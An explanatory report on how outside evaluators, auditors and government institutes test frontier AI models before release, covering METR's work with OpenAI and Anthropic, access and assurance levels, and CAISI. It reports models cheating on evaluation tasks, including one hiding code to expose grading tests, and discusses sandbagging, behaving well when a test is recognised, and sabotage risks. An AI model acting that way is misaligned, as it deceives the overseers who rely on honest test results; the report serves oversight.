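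METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to nearly 6 hours. GPT-5's had been 2 hours 17 minutes. An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of these and scored them as failures. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the estimate to about 3 hours 50 minutes but would not have changed METR's conclusions.

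The check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, was weaker. METR found no sign of it in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, but only 31 came from a capability test, and 11 of those used an early snapshot of the model. Even if all 31 were clean, the true rate of sandbagging on such tasks could be as high as 9%, by the same calculation used when a safeguard test finds no failures. The monitor could also have missed cases, since it had caught only 79% of artificial examples in an earlier trial. METR acknowledged that its evidence on sandbagging was weak.

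A company may use a model internally long before release, so METR also tried to assess models that did not yet exist. It extrapolated the growth in the time horizons of OpenAI's models over the next six months, which gave a worst case of about 13 hours by April 2026. It then used a more cautious limit of 20 hours, partly because of confidential information from OpenAI, and judged that the risk from both dangers would be low even at that level.

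The forecast assumed no breakthroughs and covered only OpenAI. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. One developer's trend was evidently a poor guide to how fast the industry could move, though this result does not refute the forecast.

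The process ended on 19 November, when METR published the evaluation. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review it for confidential material but not review its conclusions about safety. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. METR was free to publish anything based only on access that had since become public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

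### What each kind of access can reveal

People who argue about whether an evaluator had enough access often mix up access to the model, information about the model, and time. Charnock and colleagues separate the three in their January 2026 paper and ask what each can add to a test.

**Access to the model.** Some evaluators get no access to a model before release and have to test the public product. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the difficulties evaluators had testing Claude Fable 5 this way. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Opus 4.8 could answer a flagged request instead of Fable 5, and only a separate log recorded when it had. Through the programming interface, which most evaluators used, a flagged request produced a refusal. Evaluators had to choose between scoring Fable 5 alone and scoring the product as customers would experience it.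 They could not test Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

With black-box access, an evaluator can send the unreleased model questions and read its answers, but cannot inspect its internal workings. Black-box access may also include the model's written reasoning, snapshots from training, a helpful-only version, and the ability to switch filters on and off. These additions help the evaluator tell a refusal from a lack of ability. Written reasoning can also show that a model failed a task because it misunderstood the instructions, or that it considered a dangerous action and decided against it.

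Black-box testing is poor at finding rare behaviour. Suppose that a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only ask questions would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token. The tester can then calculate the chance of the dangerous answer without waiting for the model to produce it:

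log P(answer) = Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens).

An evaluator can compute the probability of one exact wording with a single pass through the model, but the model could express the same dangerous idea in many ways.

Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own data. An evaluator can use it to draw out an ability that prompting misses, or to test how easily someone could train the safeguards away. An evaluator who can also see the filters' responses can tell whether a filter or the model itself stopped a request.

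White-box access adds the model's full internal activity and its gradients, which show how small changes would alter its output. This may help an evaluator detect sandbagging or a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A black-box tester might never guess the trigger, even with all the training data. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a company's closed model, so most of the evidence for its value comes from models with public weights.

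**Information about the model.** An evaluator who knows which dangerous subjects were in the training data can write questions about them. One who has the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, can tell whether the model lacked an ability or was told not to use it. Evaluators can learn from internal test reports whether a company ran a test several times and published the best result, or tested only the version with safeguards. Technical details of the safeguards show an evaluator where to attack them.

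An evaluator with one to three weeks can usually run existing tests and find obvious problems, but has little chance to design tests for the new model or repeat ones that failed for technical reasons. More time can prevent both false alarms and missed dangers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

These kinds of access depend on one another. An evaluator who has only four days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal reports. Extra time does little to help an evaluator find a backdoor if they can only ask the model questions.

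Charnock and colleagues combine the three kinds of access into three levels. Each one includes everything in the level before it.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers, written reasoning, training snapshots, helpful-only version, control of filters | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling controls, filter responses | Activations, gradients, custom training objectives, full access to filters |
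| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, company's statements about its own tests, how the safeguards work | Detailed test methods, tool configurations, settings for running the model | Full internal reports and transcripts, breakdown of training data, staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

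The paper presents the first level as the minimum for a frontier model under the EU code, and the second as "clearly within reach" for companies. Both judgements are open to dispute, because the code's standard is "appropriate" access, which it doesn't define exactly, and the researchers could see only the arrangements that companies and evaluators had made public.

METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max falls short of these levels most clearly on time. METR had snapshots, some written reasoning and OpenAI's statements about its own results, which are much of what Level 1 requires. But it had less than half the minimum time, and lost part of that to the bug.

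### Apollo Research and Claude Sonnet 4.5

Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Apollo found low rates of deception but warned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests.

To test this explanation, Apollo would have needed to try different scenarios or examine the model's internal activity to see whether recognising a test changed its choices. It did not have time for different scenarios, and black-box access does not let an evaluator see internal activity. Anthropic could truthfully report that an outside evaluator had found little deception, and Apollo could truthfully add that this result might not mean much. A reader who learned only that Apollo had tested the model would not know about that caveat.

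### How METR's evaluations have changed

METR's access to unreleased models has generally improved since early 2025, but the models have become harder to measure at the same time.

OpenAI gave METR an early snapshot of GPT-4.5 a week before its release in February 2025. OpenAI also shared some technical information and a subset of its own benchmark results, according to a copy of METR's post in Longterm Wiki's *METR's GPT-4.5 pre-deployment evaluations*. METR's preliminary tests placed the model between two older ones, GPT-4o and o1. METR thought GPT-4.5 was unlikely to pose large risks, mainly because of what it already knew about models of that generation. It did not think its tests or OpenAI's results were enough to rule out such risks.

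By that August, when METR reported on GPT-5, OpenAI was letting METR read the model's reasoning and was answering its checklist of questions. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the report. METR's Lucas Sato later listed what METR had removed from the public version: details of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of these cuts affected the conclusions. Outsiders cannot check this, though they know from his list what kind of material is missing.

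For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up its coding software, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. This was the fullest list of access METR had published for an OpenAI model, though it did not include log-probabilities, fine-tuning or activations. The evaluation still did not produce a reliable measurement.

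The problem was cheating. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
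|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success rather than failure had changed the estimate by about 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it changed Sol's more than twentyfold. METR (2026) did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of Sol's abilities.

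METR's own measurement of Sol failed, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than it seems because METR relied on the developer's data.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's bad behaviour was visible. OpenAI had noticed incidents during internal use and told METR about them, which suggested that the company's monitoring could also catch more serious misalignment. OpenAI had also avoided training the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. A later model with far fewer incidents could be better behaved or better at hiding its bad behaviour, and METR could not tell which from a standard pre-release test. METR wrote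 that telling the difference would require deep access to a company's internal systems. METR (2025) had already announced plans to assess companies as a whole instead of one model at a time.

METR's work with Anthropic has concentrated on whether models can automate AI research. In March 2026, METR had access to an early version of Mythos Preview for a limited period. The main result, reported in online notes titled *METR*, is that the model rediscovered four of five key insights on an unpublished machine-learning problem, while Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would take several days to a week to find, test and implement the insights. The model was weaker at judging which ideas were good, and it drew conclusions too confidently. The test covered only one problem and five insights, which is a very small sample.

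Anthropic lets outside evaluators test versions of a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. METR tested Mythos 5 and agreed with Anthropic that the model could not automate AI research. METR reached a similar result for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 in several preliminary tests. The model did better than public models, especially on tasks with clear scores and objective feedback, but Anthropic still judged it well below its human researchers.

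Anthropic published these findings in its own system cards. METR's list of evaluation reports has no separate entry for Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1, although it has entries for GPT-5.6 Sol and for Claude Opus 5.5, which METR tested before its release in September. The main public account of METR's evaluation of the two Mythos models therefore comes from their developer. The account may still be accurate, but Anthropic has more control over what readers learn.

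### Who pays, who chooses and who can object

Donations provide most of METR's income. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from the employees of frontier developers. Its funders include UK AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it is unlikely to need a developer's money soon.

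METR needs access to developers' models. Companies also give it large numbers of free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. As a charity with $71 million in new commitments, METR could presumably buy the tokens, but it could not buy early access to a model that is not on sale. A developer that disliked a report could decline to let METR test its next model before release.

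METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the project, a pilot review of several developers. For example, it offered them a "silent exit option". There is no public evidence that METR has softened a conclusion to keep a company happy. If commercial relationships did influence an evaluator, though, the effect might be in which questions it chose not to ask or which terms it accepted, and this would be hard for outsiders to spot.

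The developer's choice of evaluator also affects which results exist. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve came from partnerships with developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. METR has also tested models from Google and xAI, but the list includes no separate reports on them. A company that never invites an evaluator will never receive an unfavourable report before release, so the companies with the most published criticism may be the ones that allowed the most scrutiny.

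Publication rights vary from project to project. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post on Sol, as it had seven months earlier for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and told them it was not asking for approval. It made minor changes in response to their comments. The report still omitted some details, and METR had to judge which of them mattered to its conclusions.

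METR has another protection when it reviews a document that the company will publish. It read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to revise the public version to resemble it. METR promised to publish an updated review if changes in the public version materially affected its opinions. That promise makes it harder for a company to show its reviewer a more convincing document than the one it publishes.

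### Why companies limit access

Companies limit access mainly to protect secrets, maintain security and save staff time. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and internal design, which competitors would like to know. An evaluator who works with several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

Security becomes more important as evaluators get more access. A list of successful attacks on a model's filters or a helpful-only model would be useful to criminals. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, they systematically probed the publicly accessible parts of its infrastructure. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The summer's failed sandboxes are another reason for caution.

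To give outside evaluators access, the developer has to write a contract, set up accounts, answer questions and check the report for secrets, often in the busy weeks before a launch. Longer evaluations may delay the launch. The model may also change during the evaluation, so the evaluators may test a different version from the one customers get.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems. An evaluator can fine-tune a model or study its activity through a programming interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Other industries give auditors accounts that expire automatically, let them see only the documents they need, and have them read the most sensitive ones in a supervised room. A dedicated liaison could spare the rest of the company's staff from interruptions.

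Evaluators can also protect information better. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Some technical fixes are less mature. Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments, could let an evaluator run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets, but all parties have to be online at the same time. Zero-knowledge proofs could confirm a claim about a model without revealing the data behind it, but they are still inefficient for very large computations. Neither would help when a model changes a week before release. In that case, it may be more practical to start the evaluation on an early snapshot and repeat the most important tests on the final version. METR did roughly this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though the schedule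 left little time to repeat tests.

### Minimum conditions for an outside evaluation

At present, evaluators who want better terms usually have to negotiate them individually. In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Under the standard, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluators should have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing. Where relevant, the developer should also tell them about the system prompt, the training process and data, its own test results, and vulnerabilities it already knows about. If customers will be able to fine-tune a model, evaluators should be able to as well. This last condition is sensible because evaluators who test only the original model would miss what customers could turn it into.

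A shared standard saves time on each contract and gives an evaluator an easy way to explain to readers what was missing from a particular engagement. METR's *Careers* page says that METR contributed to AEF-1, so organisations that stand to benefit from better access helped write its conditions. That is not a strong objection, since they also know best what their tests require, but companies may see the standard as a starting point for negotiation.

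AEF-1 would not help people who test models without permission. Experts at a workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton called for legal protection for outside evaluators as well as standard practices, according to Princeton CITP. Such protection would matter most for models from companies that don't invite outside testers, because independent researchers could look for flaws with less fear of being sued, although they would still have to wait until the model was public.

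The standard's main weakness is that developers and evaluators can disagree about what counts as "sufficient" access, as they can about "appropriate" access in the EU code. Charnock and colleagues propose more specific access levels, and an evaluator could refuse any work that fell below a given level. A refusal would put real pressure on a developer if the other capable evaluators also refused. Otherwise, the developer could hire a less demanding evaluator and still announce that an independent organisation had tested its model.

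## Audits and evaluators working inside the company

Outside evaluators can learn how a model answers questions by querying it. They have to examine the company's systems and records and talk to its employees to find out who inside the company can copy the model's weights, what staff let the model do on the company's own computers, and whether anyone followed the safety framework before approving the release.

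### How a sound test can mislead

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company's risk from one part of it, such as a single model. The error can occur even when the test of that part is sound. A developer runs many models at once, including research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and an evaluator may see only the safest one. A model's behaviour also depends on the software around it. If the developer relaxes a filter or connects a new tool a week after the test, the result describes an earlier version of the product. A model that refuses a harmful request may still help a user who splits the work into harmless-looking requests across several accounts.

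A company can guard its public interface with logins, usage limits and filters but store the model's weights insecurely. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the evaluator tested. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier companies have already had AI research secrets stolen.

A frontier AI audit starts from a claim or a rule rather than a model. The auditor might ask whether a company did everything its framework required before a release, then look for evidence wherever it is. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and governance, meaning who makes decisions and under what incentives. They also want auditors to judge companies against the law and good industry practice as well as the companies' own promises, because otherwise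 a company that promised very little would pass easily.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits of the same company can differ greatly in how much the auditor checked. In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show readers this difference. An auditor at level 1 or 2 can catch mistakes and carelessness, while an auditor at level 3 or 4 also tries to catch lies by the company.

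| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | One system, mostly through an interface, and a little internal information, over a few weeks or months | Most of what the company says | The system examined has no glaring problems |
| 2: moderate | Some of the internals of key systems, samples of logs, decision records and staff from several departments, over at least some months | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving it | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules for a particular model |
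| 3: high | The full internals of all models, complete records of computing use, and anything else it asks for, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
| 4: very high | Everything, continuously, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has a method of evasion unknown to well-funded experts | The company is keeping to an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

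Suppose a company says it has not secretly trained a more powerful model. A level 1 auditor would ask the company and record its answer. A level 2 auditor would look at some records of how the company allocated its computing power, but could still miss a hidden training run. A level 3 auditor would try to account for all the computing power, and a level 4 auditor would also test the hardware in case someone had falsified the records.

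The level describes how confident the auditor is, so it is not a grade for the company. An auditor could reach level 3 and report with high confidence that a company's safeguards are bad.

Brundage and colleagues call level 1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They suggest level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January, they thought it could be ready by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. They give early 2027 as a possible date for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4, again assuming heavy investment. The date for level 4 looks optimistic to the extent that it depends on hardware verification tools that are still at the research stage.

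The paper's cost estimates, described there as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. A leading developer could afford any of these, so money is probably not the main obstacle. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would gain from more demand for outside review, but this has little bearing on whether the levels are useful for describing audits.

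### A level 1 audit: METR and the sabotage risk report

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits. In the report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own against people's wishes. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Its main reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

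For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the full, unredacted report and other material Anthropic shared: an internal critique by Anthropic staff, samples of data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, as it had done with OpenAI, and followed up in writing and in interviews. Its questions included how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it.

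METR also compared the full report with the public version, which readers could not do themselves. It found that the redactions were fairly small, that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, and that the stated reasons for them (preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets) were justified. Some of the redacted details mattered to METR's conclusions, including how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the figures but asked it to tell readers what kind of information was missing, and the published report does so.

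The review also led to changes. An earlier draft listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. The final version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them in the meantime. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might act on bad aims almost by instinct, without writing down reasoning that would reveal them. METR considered this unlikely, and thought a model of such limited ability would pose little risk of sabotage even then.

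This stays at level 1 because METR had to take so much on trust. It could check whether Anthropic's argument was sound and whether the documents supported it, but for many of the answers it had to assume Anthropic was acting in good faith. It also could not publish Anthropic's replies to the checklist.

METR and Anthropic have since repeated the exercise. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear, with some places where more analysis would help. METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument about models that automate AI research, objecting in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR published the updated review alongside the original, with an appendix on the differences, so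 readers can see how the changes it expected from Anthropic affected its opinion. This public disagreement shows that METR does more than endorse its client's work, though Anthropic did not need METR's agreement to keep selling the models.

### Two assessments on company premises

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that some safeguards are very hard to assess in any other way. Monitoring a company's internal agents, for example, depends on live systems that change constantly, and a copy made for outsiders may not match them. Working on site can also be safer for the company, because evaluators can use its laptops in a supervised room and nobody has to send them access credentials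 over the internet.

METR carried out the first such assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The two organisations arranged a single engagement, with only tentative plans for a follow-up. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed one in less than a day. METR's public account describes no formal way to take a finding to someone more senior if Anthropic had declined to act.

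In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had behaved during the Hugging Face incident. They had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI agreed to further visits, for a total of six days, so that the evaluators could ask how the company had compiled the data and address gaps in an earlier version of their report. They could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly.

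The evaluators also had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages that the agents had left on a shared board, far more than a small team could read. Reading the messages at five seconds each would take one person more than nine months of full-time work. The team gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and this cost about $400,000 in computing credits. That amount alone is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire level 1 audit.

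OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The published report explains the limits on access and how much the redactions matter. In both assessments, the evaluators got closer to a company's internal workings than a level 1 auditor would, but neither assessment covered enough of the company or lasted long enough to reach level 2.

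### What the companies promised next, and what they still had to settle

The heads of both companies have since promised to go further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host an outside team with ongoing access. The team would have desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Under his proposal, Anthropic could redact information that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to someone else or a danger to security, but it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman of OpenAI then also committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

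The value of these promises depends on the terms. Charnock and colleagues discuss seven choices: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what contract they work under, what they publish, and whom they can turn to if the company ignores them.

They recommend starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can reach, and the alignment of models throughout training. Evaluators should be able to test systems, read documents and talk to staff, because each source is a check on the others. For instance, an interview may reveal that nobody follows a written procedure. However, staff may become guarded around evaluators or move awkward conversations where evaluators cannot see them.

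A fixed visit is easy to plan but can end just as the evaluators find something interesting, and its results go out of date as the company changes its systems. Charnock and colleagues therefore favour a continuous presence, which would let evaluators check that repairs had worked. But people who share an office for years may become reluctant to criticise one another. Rotating the evaluators would help, though each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems from scratch. Colleagues who work elsewhere could also review the findings. Unannounced visits give a better picture of ordinary work but are hard to arrange when every visitor needs vetting and supervision.

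The paper recommends publishing detailed reports at least every three months, with the evaluators controlling the text and stating whether any redactions affect their conclusions. Some companies may want an exit clause that lets them block publication of the findings. This could persuade a nervous company to take part, but the public might then learn only that an assessment had happened, and could easily mistake that for a good result.

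If the evaluators find something serious, a named senior employee should be responsible for the response. Unsolved problems should go to the board or a similar body and, in the worst cases, eventually to a government. Charnock and colleagues admit that companies may not agree to that last step while the assessments are voluntary.

Companies also have a legal reason to hesitate. Courts can demand an outside expert's findings, as one did when it ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that invites evaluators in may therefore create evidence that someone later uses against it, a risk its rivals can avoid by keeping evaluators out. This is a good argument for requiring all companies to admit evaluators, because a voluntary scheme can address the risk only with careful contracts and the hope of a better reputation.

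### Inspectors, accountants and aircraft makers

Long-term inspection on company premises is normal in some other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps staff permanently at those with more than $500 billion in assets. Certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job with a bank they have examined, which makes it less tempting to go easy on a future employer.

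These examples are good evidence that a company can protect its secrets and keep operating with inspectors in the building. They are weaker evidence that resident inspectors prevent disasters, since banks and nuclear plants must also follow many other rules. Unlike METR at Anthropic and OpenAI, the inspectors also have the advantage of representing a public authority, so a bank cannot remove examiners it dislikes.

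Financial auditing is closer to what Brundage and colleagues propose, because private firms do the work. Auditors routinely examine highly confidential records. They follow common standards, so investors can compare very different companies. They also check a company's internal controls as well as its figures. In principle, their duty to investors and the public comes before their duty to the client.

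However, the client usually chooses and pays the auditor. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting for it. Andersen therefore had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron's managers, and it sometimes audited work it had helped to design. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act restricted such conflicts and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The board has repeatedly found auditors who were careless or who followed the procedure without looking for deeper problems. Brundage and colleagues also cite Wirecard, a German payments company, as a case where reliance on large clients distorted auditors' incentives.

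Many people also believe that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise only "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are right. AI companies could benefit from the same misunderstanding if they advertised a level 1 audit without saying how much the auditor had taken on trust.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows the danger of letting a manufacturer's own employees check its products. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two crashes killed 346 people, and in 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems. Most pre-release testing of AI models is still a form of self-certification, though companies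 now invite outsiders to check parts of it.

### What AI auditing lacks

An accountant checks a company's books against accounting rules that the company did not write. Frontier AI has no equivalent criteria that are detailed and widely accepted. The AEF-1 standard covers how evaluators should work, but not how safe a model or company has to be. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own safety framework, but that framework may be weak or recently changed.

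There is no established system for accrediting frontier AI auditors or removing bad ones. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the accounting oversight board, which would set standards, repeat some audits to check the results, and withdraw credentials from auditors who did poor work. They want many of its board members to come from outside the AI and auditing industries, to keep either from controlling it.

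Qualified people are scarce too. In January 2026 the specialised non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred people working full-time on frontier AI. That may be enough for basic coverage, since two resident evaluators at each of a dozen companies would be 24 people. But a level 2 audit also needs specialists in security, biology and corporate governance. In addition, people who know frontier AI well enough to audit it often hold shares in the companies.

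Auditors find it harder to stay independent when there are so few developers. In other fields, a common rule of thumb is that an auditor's independence is in doubt if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to meet the 15% limit, and ten to meet the 10% limit. Illinois now requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, which should bring in more auditors but does not remove this problem.

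Insurers could pay for audits instead, or a regulator could pay from a fund that every developer contributed to. Insurers have a particularly good reason to want accurate results, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one arrangement, since there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. But auditors would still need the developer's permission to work inside the company, as METR does now, unless someone other than the developer chose them and guaranteed their access, as well as paying them.

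## How governments test models before release

The US CAISI and UK AISI test frontier models before release. Governments fund them, so they do not depend on developers for income, and their testers can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators rarely have. But both organizations still need a developer's agreement to see an unreleased model. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that also gave US security agencies a part in testing, but the White House has not published the order's detailed rules.

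### CAISI's agreements with developers

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. These gave NIST, the institute's parent agency, access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements had no provision for telling the public about the tests. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

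The companies often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can test models before and after release, and it also does research with the companies. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, which should let officials use questions and attack tools that they could not show to a company.

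CAISI gets much of its expertise from other parts of the government through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members from November 2024: the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, with ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. They work on nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses of AI. For example, a scientist at a weapons laboratory can judge whether a model's explanation of how to process nuclear material would work, which a machine-learning researcher probably cannot do.

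### Forty evaluations and a handful of reports

By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. The public has seen few of the results. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since 2025, every evaluation of a specific model that NIST lists on CAISI's news page has been of a Chinese model, from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot AI. CAISI can test these without an agreement because their developers make them publicly available. For unreleased American models, readers depend mostly on what the developers choose to include in their system cards.

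In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter released later that month (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He agreed that the government had to guard against theft of the technology and attacks by other states, but asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible because outside researchers build on its findings.

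Since November, CAISI has published assessments of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, and advice on handling incidents during training and testing. These publications, which are on NIST's list, suggest that an Associated Press report from that month, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), is too sweeping when it says that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Published results are lacking for American models, which are the ones that CAISI sees before release.

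CAISI is also small and unsettled. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Its director left within days of arriving in April 2026, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress a finding to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, but without published results outsiders would struggle to tell whether a finding had been softened or suppressed.

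### A flaw that OpenAI fixed in a day

The best-documented case of a CAISI finding that changed a product concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to the system, which helped its team learn how the parts fitted together, and then red-teamed the released version in July 2025.

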